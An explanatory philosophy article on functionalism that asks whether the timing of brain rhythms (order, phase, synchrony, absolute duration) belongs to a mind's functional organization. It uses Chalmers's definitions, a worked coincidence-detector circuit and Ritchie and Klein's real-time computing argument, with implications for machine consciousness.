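# Fine-grained functionalism and whether the timing of brain oscillations belongs to a mind's functional organization

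## Functional organization, grain and brain rhythms

Functionalism is the view that a system has a mind because of its functional organization, whatever the system is made of. Functional organization is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. Functionalists disagree about how much detail to include in this pattern. Brain rhythms are a hard case. Electrical activity in the brain rises and falls in waves, which are often synchronized between distant regions. If two systems see, remember and answer questions equally well, but only one does so with synchronized rhythms, it is unclear whether they have the same functional organization.

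Most of the interest in whether brain rhythms belong to functional organization comes from questions about consciousness. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel in calling a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate. Functionalists about consciousness hold that systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. On that view, if rhythms are not part of functional organization, their absence is no reason to deny that a machine is conscious. If they are part of it, a machine could give the same answers as a person and still lack something that experience requires.

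### Pain, octopuses and multiple realizability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates the theory with a deliberately simple account of pain. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this account, anything with an internal state in that role is in pain. In humans the state might be the firing of a certain type of nerve fibre, but an android with a different kind of state in the same role would also be in pain.

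That last step relies on multiple realizability, the claim that a single kind of mental state can occur in physically very different things. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against identity theorists, who held that every kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam pointed out that many different animals seem able to feel pain, including primates, birds, reptiles and octopuses. If the identity theorists were right, all these animals would have to share a physical-chemical state that is present exactly when they are in pain. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false. Functionalism avoids the problem because it requires only that the animals have states that play the same role. In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added that many ordinary kinds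 of things, such as mousetraps, can also be physically realized in different ways.

The octopus argument, though, is open to an objection about grain, which is how finely one divides a system's parts, states and moments when describing its organization. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, reports this objection from William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale. People use "pain" loosely, and if we describe brains just as loosely, human and octopus brains have as much in common as human and octopus pain. If we describe the brains closely, they differ, but a close description of what pain does in each animal will also turn up differences. Putnam's conclusion seemed easy to reach partly because he compared minds described at a coarse grain with brains described at a fine one.

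### Components, states and dependencies

To talk about grain with any precision one needs a definition of functional organization that has a place for it. Chalmers (1995) supplied one in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. To specify a functional organization, on his account, is to specify:

1. how many components there are;
2. how many states each of them can be in;
3. the rules of dependence, which say what state each component goes into, given the "previous states" of every component and whatever inputs arrive, and what the system puts out, given the states its components were in before.

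Nothing further goes in. What the components are, and what their states consist of, stays open. In notation that is not Chalmers's own, write $s_i(t)$ for the state of component $i$ at step $t$, and $x(t)$ for the input at that step. With $n$ components, the dependency relations are then a set of rules

$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), x(t)\big),$$

one for each component, plus a rule that gives the output. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into $n$ parts with the right number of states each, in such a way that the causal relations among the parts follow the rules. Chalmers's example is a brain and a silicon system that share the organization of the brain's neurons. He adds a requirement that the two be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization, and the twin plainly does not share his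 experiences.

One brain has many organizations in this sense. Chalmers notes that the two hemispheres probably realize a simple organization of two components. If each hemisphere is described as having just two states, active and quiet, the pair has four joint states, and without inputs a table of four rows would hold all the rules. Chalmers counts about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, and if each is described as having only two states, firing and silent, the number of joint states is 2 to the power of 10<sup>11</sup>. Both descriptions are true of the same brain. But two suitably wired relays could realize the four-row table, and hardly anyone would credit them with a mind. Because some grains are too coarse to be useful, Chalmers claims only that organization at a "fine enough grain" fixes experience.

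Theories of consciousness differ over which grain of description is useful. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) orders the possible levels from behaviour, the coarsest, to microphysics, the finest, and sorts the theories by level. Global workspace theory, on which a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes, sits at the computational level, one step below behaviour. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of the physical system, sits one level lower, and John Searle's biological naturalism lower still, at the level of the whole organism. Accepting functionalism does not settle the question. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) adopts functionalism as a working hypothesis and must still determine which functional organization is the right one.

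Time enters Chalmers's definition only through the word "previous". The $t$ in the rules above counts steps, not their duration, so under this definition a silicon system that went through the brain's transitions at a thousandth of the speed would realize the same organization. Putnam's older formulation of functionalism also leaves out duration. It modelled the mind on a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>", which doesn't specify how long anything takes. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in a talk titled *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, remarks that classical functionalists tended to ignore time altogether. A machine's speed, for example, doesn't affect whether it runs Microsoft Word. His own view is that changing the timing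 of a brain process makes it a different process, though sometimes only slightly.

### Spikes, rhythms and phase

A neuron's spike, or action potential, is a sudden electrical discharge. It leads the cell to release chemicals at its synapses, the junctions with other cells, which make those cells more or less likely to spike. Most people picture this signaling between cells when they think of a brain as a network.

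The consensus paper *Brain rhythms in cognition* (Keitel, Keitel and colleagues, 2025) defines brain rhythms, or oscillations, as periodic changes in the excitability of neuronal populations. The cells fire readily for only part of each cycle. Loops between excitatory cells and the inhibitory cells that restrain them are enough to generate such a rhythm. Its frequency depends on, among other things, how strongly the excitatory cells drive the loop, how long signals take to travel and how slowly the inhibition wears off. Neuroscientists sort the frequencies, in cycles per second (Hz), into conventional bands. The cycle lengths in the table, in milliseconds, are 1,000 divided by the frequency.

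| Band | Frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1–4 Hz | 250–1,000 ms |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | 125–250 ms |
| Alpha | 8–14 Hz | about 71–125 ms |
| Beta | 14–30 Hz | about 33–71 ms |
| Gamma | 30–120 Hz | about 8–33 ms |

The borders between frequency bands are partly a historical accident. Keitel and colleagues trace them to the low sensitivity of early recordings. Real rhythms overlap and vary between people and between tasks.

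Phase is the point an oscillation has reached in its cycle, given as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. If a peak counts as 0 degrees, the trough of a smooth wave is at 180. Converting an angle to a length of time requires knowing the frequency. A quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, lasts 25 milliseconds at 10 Hz and a little over 6 milliseconds at 40 Hz. Interest in phase goes back at least to 1933, when the physiologist George Bishop stimulated a rabbit's optic nerve at regular intervals and saw the size of the cortex's response rise and fall rhythmically. Physiologists took this to mean that the effect of a stimulus depends on the phase of the cortex's rhythm when the stimulus arrives.

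Two oscillations are phase-locked when the difference between their phases stays stable. For example, two 10 Hz rhythms are phase-locked if one is always 90 degrees behind the other. A 10 Hz and an 11 Hz rhythm that don't influence each other are not phase-locked, because the faster one gains a full cycle on the slower every second, so their phase difference keeps changing. A rhythm can also lock to an outside stimulus, such as a flickering light. Synchrony is the special case of phase-locking in which the phase difference is near zero, so activity in separate places occurs at nearly the same time.

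Most human evidence about these rhythms comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) explains the physics. At an active synapse, charged particles flow across the cell's membrane, and an opposing current elsewhere along the cell balances them. Together these currents create a small voltage in the surrounding tissue that falls off with the square of the distance. An electrode therefore picks up a signal only when the currents of many cells overlap in time. Synaptic currents are slow enough to overlap easily. Spikes produce stronger currents, but the strongest fields they generate last less than 2 milliseconds, and neighbouring neurons rarely fire that close together. A single scalp electrode records a blurred sum over 10 square centimetres or more, which usually has little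 discernible relation to the firing of any one neuron.

A rhythm in an EEG is thus a sign that a great many cells are coordinated. A rhythm that spans much of the brain is called a large-scale oscillation. It is less clear which cells are synchronized. Inhibitory cells are far fewer than excitatory ones but play a crucial part in generating rhythms, so, as Keitel and colleagues point out, recordings at this scale could show phase-locked rhythms even where the excitatory cells do not fire in synchrony.

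By Chalmers's definition, a rhythm belongs to the brain's functional organization only if something else in the brain depends on it. Many neuroscientists doubt that anything does. According to *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment*, neurons do not normally communicate through the voltage field, and most such fields result from communication between neurons rather than cause it. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, compares this position to treating the rhythms as the hum of an old computer. He thinks instead that rhythms and spikes affect each other, though he grants that the physical basis of the rhythms is controversial.

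However, the coordinated timing of cells could affect what the brain does even if the field they produce, which an electrode records, has no effect. On one long-standing and contested hypothesis, a neuron responds more strongly to spikes that arrive together than to the same spikes spread out. If that is right, the timing of its inputs affects what the neuron does next, and so belongs to the causal pattern. A description in Chalmers's style has a grain in time as well as in parts, and whether it captures spike timing depends on the length of its steps. With steps of 100 milliseconds, four whole cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm fall within a single step, and the description omits which spikes coincided.

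### Three views of how much detail matters

Fine-grained functionalism is the view that consciousness depends on functional detail finer than broad cognitive roles, possibly including timing. Campero and colleagues use the label for Godfrey-Smith's position that large-scale rhythms are probably part of what makes a brain conscious. However, a fine-grained account need not include timing. Chalmers calls the organization that matters in his account fine-grained and usually describes it neuron by neuron, but his definition does not specify durations.

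On the coarse-grained view, broad roles such as perceiving, broadcasting information or binding features (joining the redness and the squareness of one object) are enough for consciousness, however a system carries them out. Even if brains bind features by synchrony, a machine that bound them by some other means would have what consciousness needs as far as binding goes.

Input-output functionalism is the extreme case, on which only the mapping from a system's inputs to its outputs matters. Campero and colleagues borrow an example from computer science to show what this leaves out. Bubble sort and merge sort turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one by different procedures, and an input-output functionalist ignores the difference. Pelczar, who defends a version of the view in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, tests it on Blockhead, a thought experiment that goes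 back to Block. A computer running an enormous set of spreadsheets replaces a person's brain. At each moment the computer finds the body's current sensory state in the first column, sends the body the motor command in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The sheets are filled in so that the body behaves just as it did before. An input-output functionalist has to say that this system has the same mind as the person. According to Pelczar, most functionalists think that the internal wiring matters and would say that the system may have no mind at all.

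Different kinds of functionalist therefore treat the two systems in the opening question differently. An input-output functionalist ignores the rhythms unless they alter the system's output. A coarse-grained functionalist counts them only if the system without them fails to fill one of the broad roles. A fine-grained functionalist may hold that their absence is itself a difference in organization, and perhaps one that decides whether the system is conscious.

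Fine-grained functionalism is easy to confuse with the view that biology contributes something to consciousness over and above anything it does. Some philosophers hold this view, and Pelczar reads Block as one of them. For them, no description of functional organization, however fine, would be enough, so the question of grain hardly arises. Godfrey-Smith also calls his outlook biological, but he explicitly denies that two systems that do exactly the same things, internally and externally, could differ in consciousness. He claims that a brain and a computer do different things inside, whatever program the computer runs. He therefore shares enough ground with coarse-grained functionalists to argue with them about which of those differences matter to consciousness.

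The phase-tagged network fits neither of these views neatly. Each unit in this type of artificial network has a phase value as well as a strength, and equal phases mark features as belonging together. If the units for "red" and "square" both have a phase of 40 degrees and those for "green" and "round" have a phase of 200, the network represents a red square and a green disc, though nothing in the hardware needs to oscillate.

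## Order, relative timing and absolute timing

Suppose that two populations of neurons, A and B, each fire at 40 Hz. For simplicity, suppose also that all the cells in a population fire together once per cycle, so each population sends out one volley of spikes every 25 milliseconds (ms). B's volleys come 2.5 ms after A's, a phase lag of 36 degrees, or a tenth of a cycle. Both populations send signals to another cell, the receiver, which fires only if a signal from A and a signal from B arrive within 5 ms of each other. They do, so the receiver fires 40 times a second.

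If the path from B to the receiver is lengthened so that B's signals take an extra 7.5 ms to arrive, they reach the receiver 10 ms after A's, a lag of 144 degrees, and 15 ms before A's next volley. Both gaps are longer than 5 ms, so the receiver stops firing, although A and B still fire at 40 Hz exactly as before. The receiver is an idealization, and experiments would have to determine how closely real neurons resemble it. But the circuit is simple enough to show what a description loses when it leaves out some of the timing.

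### Three grades of temporal structure

Order, the weakest grade, consists only of which events come before which. The original circuit repeats the sequence A, B, receiver, and the delayed circuit repeats A, B. Someone who knew only the order could see that the receiver had stopped firing but not explain why, since the signals from A and B alternate in both circuits.

Relative timing adds proportions, meaning the ratios between intervals and the phases of events within a cycle. Phase belongs here because it is itself a ratio:

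$$\text{phase lag} = 360^\circ \times \frac{\text{lag}}{\text{length of the cycle}}$$

Absolute timing gives durations in seconds, so it includes the overall speed that relative timing leaves out. In music, a list of notes gives their order, a score without a tempo marking adds their relative timing, and a recording adds their absolute timing.

We can define the grades more exactly by how much the times of events can change while a description stays true. Let $g(t)$ be the new time of an event that originally happened at $t$.

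- A description of order stays true under any $g$ that keeps earlier events earlier, even if it stretches some intervals a thousandfold and leaves others alone.
- A description of relative timing stays true only if $g(t) = ct + k$ with $c$ greater than zero, so that every interval stretches or shrinks by the same factor $c$.
- A description of absolute timing stays true only if $c = 1$, which means that the whole history may start earlier or later but must run at the same speed.

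Slowing the original circuit tenfold is a change of the second kind. The cycle becomes 250 ms and the lag 25 ms, so the phase lag is still 36 degrees. The receiver has to slow down too, so its window becomes 50 ms, and it still fires once per cycle, now four times a second. If only A and B slow down and the receiver keeps its 5 ms window, the phase lag is still 36 degrees but the receiver doesn't fire.

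| Circuit | Cycle | Lag at the receiver | Phase lag | Receiver's window | Lag divided by window | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 ms | 2.5 ms | 36° | 5 ms | 0.5 | fires |
| B delayed | 25 ms | 10 ms | 144° | 5 ms | 2 | silent |
| Everything ten times slower | 250 ms | 25 ms | 36° | 50 ms | 0.5 | fires |
| Only A and B ten times slower | 250 ms | 25 ms | 36° | 5 ms | 5 | silent |

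Three of the four circuits have the same phase lag, but one of those three is silent, so relative timing includes more than phase. The receiver's behaviour depends on how the lag compares with the receiver's window. We can infer this from the ratio of lag to cycle only if the ratio of window to cycle is fixed.

Order doesn't have to involve time. Pruss (2020), in *timeless flow of consciousness*, imagines a system of gears that does all the computation of a lifetime in a single turn of a crank. Everything happens at once, yet some states still explain others, so the computation has an explanatory order without a temporal one. Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the subjective flow of consciousness requires no real time. But he allows that a thing's internal time might simply be the causal order of the interactions within it. In the brain, explanatory and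 temporal order go together because signals take time to travel. But functional organization is a pattern of dependence, so it primarily requires the order of dependence.

### Giving each dependency a delay

Chalmers's rules make the state of each part depend on the "previous" states of the others. To include durations, one can give each dependency a delay of its own:

$$s_i(t) = f_i\big(s_1(t-d_{i1}), \dots, s_n(t-d_{in}), x(t-d_{i0})\big)$$

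Here $d_{ij}$ is the time that a change in part $j$ takes to affect part $i$, and $d_{i0}$ is the time an input takes to reach part $i$. If signals from A and B each take 5 ms to reach the receiver in the original circuit, then $d_{RA}$ and $d_{RB}$ are both 5 ms. Lengthening B's path raises $d_{RB}$ to 12.5 ms. The receiver also has to hold whichever signal arrives first, so its rule must include a "waiting" state and that state's duration of 5 ms.

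With delays included, the original and delayed circuits have the same parts, states, connections and rule for the receiver, and differ only in the value of one delay. A description without delays would have to give the receiver a different rule in each circuit, so that it fires when A and B are active in one but not in the other. That would register the difference between the circuits but wrongly attribute it to the receiver, which is the same cell in both.

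The same formula can express all three grades. Delays in milliseconds give absolute timing. Dividing every duration by a reference duration, such as the length of A's cycle, leaves relative timing. In the original circuit, both delays and the receiver's window become 0.2 of a cycle, and the circuit that runs ten times slower has the same values. Keeping only the fact that each state depends on earlier ones leaves order.

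Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts its causal topology. Causal topology leaves out how the connections work, just as a graph shows which points are connected but not the lengths of the lines. He says it is preserved when a system is moved or stretched, or when a mechanical link is replaced with an electrical one. He argues that most mental properties survive all such changes.

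Stretching is not always harmless, however. If signals travel at one metre per second, an extra 7.5 millimetres of fibre between B and the receiver is enough to silence the receiver. Chalmers would presumably reply that this stretch alters the pattern of interaction and so does not preserve the causal topology. That seems right, but then we can't tell whether a stretch preserves the topology without knowing the delays.

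Chalmers still calls a system an isomorph, his word for a system with the same organization, if it runs "much faster or slower" than the original. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, objects to leaving out time. He points out that psychologists test theories of mental processes by measuring reaction times, so they rely on how long the steps of a process take. A system that does a task serially and one that does parts of it in parallel may compute the same function, but their speeds help to tell them apart. Miłkowski therefore wants an account of physical computation to cover the whole causal mechanism, including its timing.

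His argument shows that duration is good evidence about organization, but not that duration is part of it. Timing the original circuit and the one that runs ten times slower would easily distinguish them, but it would give no reason to think they are wired differently. Showing whether their difference in speed matters to a mind needs a separate argument.

### The length of a step

We can describe the circuit without explicit delays by dividing time into steps and counting them. With steps of 2.5 ms, A fires every 10 steps, starting at step 0. B's signals reach the receiver one step after A's in the original circuit and four steps after in the delayed one, and the receiver's window is two steps long. (This leaves out the 5 ms that both signals spend travelling.) Chalmers's original definition can represent the longer path as a chain of three extra parts, each of which copies the state that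 the part before it had one step earlier. So the definition can represent relative timing if the steps are short enough and all last equally long. But it doesn't require equal steps, and if their lengths vary, counting them gives only order.

If the same circuit is described in steps of 25 ms, each step contains one volley from A and one from B, whatever the lag between them. Suppose the lag drifts, so that it is sometimes 2.5 ms and sometimes 10 ms, instead of being fixed by the length of a fibre. The description then shows A and B active at every step, but the receiver responds only sometimes, so no rule of the form "if A and B are active, the receiver fires" holds reliably. The length of the step is a matter of grain, and a step that is too long can hide the lag that the receiver depends on.

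The formalism does not determine how long a step should be. In *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, Brown makes the related objection that combinatorial-state automata, Chalmers's name for formal models built from rules of this kind, can perform any computation in a single step. One could write a rule that took the circuit from its state at noon to its state at one minute past, without specifying any of the volleys or coincidences in between.

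Putnam used this freedom to argue against functionalism. He divided seven minutes in the life of an arbitrary object, such as a rock, into one-minute intervals. He defined state *a* as whatever physical condition the rock was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and state *b* as whatever condition it was in during the other three. The rock then went through the sequence *abababa*, exactly as a simple machine that alternates between two states would. The same method works for any such sequence, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary object carries out every computation of this simple kind, and that running the right program therefore can't be what makes something a mind.

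The choice of a minute was arbitrary, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects instead that Putnam's states are related only by what happened to occur in those seven minutes. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, *a* might not have led to *b*. For a system to carry out a computation, each transition must be reliable, including those that never come up on a particular run. Even reliable order is a weak requirement when states have no parts. Chalmers proves that any system containing a clock and a dial carries out every computation without inputs, the kind Putnam considered. This is one reason to require that the states be made up of the states of separate parts.

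Chalmers assumes in that discussion that time is discrete, and remarks that nothing depends on the assumption. This is true for Putnam's argument, but the length of the time step matters a good deal for the receiver. Chalmers requires the rules to be reliable, so a step can be any length for which they are. With a drifting lag, 25 ms steps are too long for this receiver, though they might be short enough for a different one.

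Chalmers allows that one could replace the step-by-step rules with differential equations, which specify how quantities change continuously. He doesn't think this is necessary, because discrete steps can approximate a continuous process as closely as one likes, and noise in the brain would mask very fine differences anyway. In the example, noise that shifted B's signals by a tenth of a millisecond wouldn't affect whether the receiver fired unless the lag were very close to 5 ms. This is a reason to stop refining the steps at some point, but it doesn't justify steps so long that they hide a lag of 10 ms.

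### When timing makes a functional difference

Suppose the receiver is replaced with one that counts volleys. It fires if at least four from A and four from B arrive within 100 ms, regardless of when they arrive in that window. In the original circuit, A's volleys arrive at 0, 25, 50 and 75 ms and B's at 2.5, 27.5, 52.5 and 77.5 ms. In the delayed circuit, B's arrive 7.5 ms later, at 10, 35, 60 and 85 ms. The receiver gets four volleys from each population in both circuits, so it fires in both, as it would with any other constant delay.

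A and B do the same thing whichever receiver they send their signals to. The lag between them belongs to the functional organization in only one case because only one of the receivers responds to it. In general, the lag belongs to the organization if changing it alone would change the state of some other part or the system's output.

The lag can meet this condition without ever changing. If B stays 2.5 ms behind A for the circuit's whole life, the coincidence-detecting receiver never stops firing, and an observer might never find out that timing matters. But the receiver would stop firing if the lag rose above 5 ms. Chalmers counts transitions that never occur on a particular run as part of a system's functional organization, so this is enough to make the lag part of it.

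What counts as a response also depends on the grain. If the lag grows from 2.5 ms to 3.5 ms, the coincidence-detecting receiver still fires, but a millisecond later. At a grain of milliseconds, the receiver is in a different state, but the delay makes no difference to a cell further along that only counts the receiver's spikes. Godfrey-Smith infers from small changes like this that functional similarity comes in degrees. The effects of a change in timing can die out within a few cells or spread through a whole brain, and anyone who thinks timing matters to consciousness needs to say which effects are important.

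### Rhythms that nothing responds to

One of Chalmers's thought experiments bears on whether a rhythm could belong to a system's functional organization if nothing responded to it. A surgeon installs a silicon copy of a neural circuit beside the original, with a switch that determines which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain. The disconnected circuit may still receive signals, so its states keep changing in step with the other's, but it sends nothing back. Chalmers calls it a "dangling" circuit and says it is irrelevant to functional organization because it does not affect other components or help direct behaviour.

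His three-part definition does not strictly exclude the dangling circuit, because one could list it as a component whose states depend on those of other components, even though none of their states depend on it. Excluding it requires the further idea that a part matters for what it does to the rest. That idea also excludes a rhythm that affects nothing. If the counting receiver is the only cell that gets signals from A and B, the lag between them has no effect, like the dangling circuit. A functionalist then has no reason to include the lag in the functional organization, however regular it is and however clearly an electrode picks it up.

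The rhythm differs from the lag because the excitatory and inhibitory cells in the loop that generates it respond to the timing of each other's signals. The timing within the loop is therefore part of the loop's organization even if nothing outside the loop uses it. The loop as a whole might still contribute nothing to the rest of the brain, just as the dangling circuit has its own inner organization but contributes nothing to the system it is attached to.

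Two populations, A and B, can also keep a constant lag for different reasons. If A drives B, the lag results from a dependency that a complete description of the organization would include. If a third population drives both, neither A nor B need respond to the other, and the lag may be a by-product. Recordings of A and B alone might look the same in both cases. So phase-locking between two rhythms does not show that any part of the brain responds to their phase difference.

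On any functionalist view, however fine-grained, a rhythm can matter to consciousness only if something responds to it. Godfrey-Smith's position therefore depends on his empirical claim that rhythms and spikes affect each other.

### Phase-locking, synchrony and brain-wide rhythms

Phase-locking belongs to relative timing, because a stable phase difference stays stable and keeps the same value when everything slows down by the same factor. But A's and B's signals are as phase-locked in the delayed circuit as in the original, at 144 degrees instead of 36. A measure of phase stability would give the same result for both circuits, although the receiver fires only in the original. The receiver fires only if the phase difference is within a certain range. At 40 Hz, B's signals may arrive up to 72 degrees before or after A's.

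Synchrony also belongs to relative timing. Exact simultaneity can be stated in terms of order, since neither event comes before the other, but no two volleys in a brain are exactly simultaneous. Synchronous volleys are only close together, and whether a gap counts as close depends on what it is compared with. A gap of 2.5 ms is small beside a window of 5 ms and large beside a window of half a millisecond. Godfrey-Smith mentions both the time a whole process takes and the simultaneity of parallel processes as facts about timing that matter to how a brain functions. The first is absolute and the second is relative, so a functionalist could accept one without the other.

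Large-scale oscillations involve both relative and absolute timing. The stable phase relation between distant regions is a matter of relative timing. The 40 Hz frequency at which they oscillate is a matter of absolute timing, because frequency is measured in cycles per second. If the brain ran ten times slower, A and B would fire at 4 Hz, well below the gamma band and on the border between delta and theta. A theory on which consciousness requires coordination between regions could still apply to the slowed brain, but one on which it requires a gamma rhythm could not, unless "gamma" meant a rhythm with a certain speed relative to the brain's other processes.

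Absolute timing can still make a functional difference if something fails to slow down with the rest. The receiver with the 5 ms window was one example. The outside world is another, since a system's organization includes its inputs and outputs. Godfrey-Smith describes experiments in which rhythms in a fly's brain locked to the flicker of the object the fly was attending to. Suppose a lamp flickering at 40 Hz drives population A. If the brain slows tenfold and the lamp doesn't, the lamp flashes ten times during each of A's cycles, and A can no longer complete one cycle per flash. This is also a change in relative timing, but between the system and its surroundings.

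Slowing the lamp as well restores every ratio. Every part then responds to every other just as it did before, so no part of the system could detect the change. If experience still changed, duration itself would have to be the cause. Chalmers admits that his thought experiment with the switch cannot rule this out directly, because a circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed would not work in a normal brain. For example, a slowed receiver with a 50 ms window, connected to the original A and B, would fire whatever the lag between them, because at 40 Hz a signal from A is never more than 12.5 ms from the nearest signal from B. He proposes slowing the rest of the brain too and running the experiment on that. This leaves open whether a change of speed alone could change experience, for example by turning red into blue, but he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to have this effect when nothing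 else could.

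## Whether timing can be part of a computation

Many functionalists accept computational functionalism, the more specific view that the organization that determines consciousness is computational. Campero and colleagues describe this organization roughly as the systematic processing of information by a physical system, and acknowledge that it has no settled definition. This leaves open whether the timing of brain rhythms is part of a computation. If a computation is only a sequence of steps, a lag of 2.5 ms matters only by affecting which steps follow, and a machine could go through the same steps without the lag. If the timing of the steps is also part of the computation, that machine carries out a different one.

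### Why models of computation count steps

In the standard sense, a computation is an explicit step-by-step procedure that gives the correct result for every relevant input. According to *Computation vs Information Processing*, Alan Turing and other logicians formalized this idea in the 1930s, and in 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts applied Turing's version to brain activity.

Turing's version is an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following instructions of the same form as those in Putnam's machine table. The computation is the resulting sequence of states and symbols, regardless of how long each step takes. Two machines that go through the same sequence carry out the same computation, even if one takes a second and the other a century.

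Computer scientists usually measure how long a procedure takes by counting its steps. Suppose a method of sorting a list needs n² steps for n items, so a list of 1,000 items takes a million steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second finishes in a millisecond. A person who follows the same method at one step a second also takes a million steps, but needs about eleven and a half days.

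One program can run on many machines because its definition leaves out how long each step takes. Campero and colleagues give the example of bubble sort, which is the same method on a Mac as on a Lenovo. If the length of each step were part of the method, moving a program to a faster processor would turn it into a different program.

A process is medium-independent if one can specify it without mentioning the physical properties of what carries it out. On the usual account of computation, which *Computing in the nick of time* (Ritchie and Klein, 2023) summarizes, a physical system carries out a computation if it has enough distinct states to stand for the symbols and those states change according to the rules. Addition is medium-independent because beads, voltages and pencil marks can all be used to do it. Catching mice is multiply realizable, since mousetraps come in many designs, but it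 isn't medium-independent, because every mousetrap has to stop a mouse, which is a physical task. On a strict reading, a medium-independent specification can't mention duration either, because how long a process takes is a physical property.

### Computing against a deadline

Ritchie and Klein argue that timing is nevertheless part of some computations. Their main example is the version of the arcade game Pac-Man for the Atari 2600 home console. In the arcade, Pac-Man eats round dots, but on the Atari he eats rectangles because the console didn't have time to draw anything better.

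The Atari had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to draw the dots as part of the background. The graphics chip drew backgrounds whose right half mirrored the left, but once a player had eaten some dots on one side, the halves no longer matched. The program had to give the chip the pattern for the left half of a line, then replace it with the pattern for the right half while the television's electron beam was crossing the screen. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, whether or not the program was ready. The processor was slow, and working out which dots were left took many operations, so the best the programmers could manage was rectangular dots.

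A program that always produced the right pattern, but only after the beam had passed, would have made the game unplayable. Ritchie and Klein conclude that in a case like this, correct timing is part of the task. Computer scientists call this real-time computing and classify deadlines by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline, like the Atari's, is a total failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, but the system can tolerate an occasional miss. A result that misses a soft deadline is still useful, though less so the later it comes.

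Real-time computing has to be on time, not just fast. A program that switched patterns too early would spoil the left half of the line, and one that switched too late would spoil the right half. Counting steps, the usual way to measure computing time, shows how the work grows with the size of the problem but not whether a result arrives when the television needs it.

One objection is that if timing is part of a computation, then cost, size and beauty should be too, since engineers care about all of them. Ritchie and Klein reply that an ugly and expensive adding machine still adds correctly. But a computer that lands an aircraft has to get its sums right at the right time, or it fails at its task.

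Another objection is that the deadline can go into the statement of the problem, so that the system has to compute A and deliver it at time T. This is still an abstract problem, so computation remains timeless. Ritchie and Klein answer that knowing when a result is due doesn't explain how a system reliably delivers it then. That is true, but the objector can agree and still say that the explanation belongs to engineering. For a functionalist, whether the organization that fixes experience includes the times matters more than which part of the explanation we call computation. The formula with delays in the previous section shows that it can include them.

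Ritchie and Klein accept that real-time computation is not medium-independent, because its deadlines depend on the hardware it works with. They still think it is multiply realizable, and compare it to a valve lifter. "Valve lifter" is a functional term, but anything that does the job in an internal combustion engine has to share some structure with a camshaft. Similarly, "B's signal arrives within 5 ms of A's" specifies a physical quantity but no material, so neurons and wires could both satisfy it. "Within a fifth of a cycle" doesn't specify a unit, though only something that happens in time can satisfy it. A functionalist who counts timing as part of a mind's functional organization therefore gives up strict medium independence, but can still hold that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of.

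### Deadlines inside the brain

Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain, too, is a computing system with real-time deadlines. The obvious deadlines apply to its output. To catch a ball, a hand has to close at the right moment. But this deadline limits only the total time between seeing the ball and closing the hand, and a brain could meet it with or without synchronized rhythms. If all the deadlines applied to output, the argument would give no reason to count phase-locking as part of the computation.

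The Atari also had an internal deadline, however. The processor had to deliver each pattern on the graphics chip's schedule, and both were parts of the console. We can likewise treat one part of a brain as the computer and the rest of the brain as the equipment it works with. In the circuit from the previous section, the receiver's 5 ms window amounts to a deadline for B, and as on the Atari, B's signals can be too early as well as too late. So the argument covers timing inside a system, as long as some part of the system responds to that timing.

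But an internal deadline may exist only because of how a particular system works. The arcade machine had better hardware for drawing the maze and the dots, so its programmers didn't face the Atari's problem, yet people played essentially the same game on both. Changing the pattern in the middle of a line was therefore only part of how the Atari ran Pac-Man. A coarse-grained functionalist can say the same about synchrony. Brains may have to keep their signals in phase because of how they bind features, and a machine that binds them differently would have no such deadline. Ritchie and Klein's argument doesn't settle this, because it starts from a task that we already know how to describe. With consciousness, we don't know whether the timing is part of what has to be computed or only part of how brains compute it.

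The argument also gives more support to relative timing, both between the parts of a system and between the system and its surroundings, than to absolute timing. Ritchie and Klein define real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, but the Atari's deadline depended on how fast its processor ran compared with the television. If the processor ran at half speed and the television also ran at half speed, taking 127.2 microseconds per line, the program would perform just as many operations per line as before, and the picture would come out right. The player would notice the change only because the player hadn't slowed down too.

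### Spike trains and strings of digits

The Atari was a digital computer, so Ritchie and Klein's argument doesn't require brains to compute in any special way. Piccinini and Bahar, in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2011), argue that brains do. They oppose the view that a kind of digital computation largely explains cognition, which *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021) calls the received view. Digital computation processes strings of digits, and analog computation processes continuous signals. Typical neural signals vary by degrees, like continuous signals, but consist of separate spikes. Piccinini and Bahar conclude that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a kind of its own, and that it needs its own mathematical theory.

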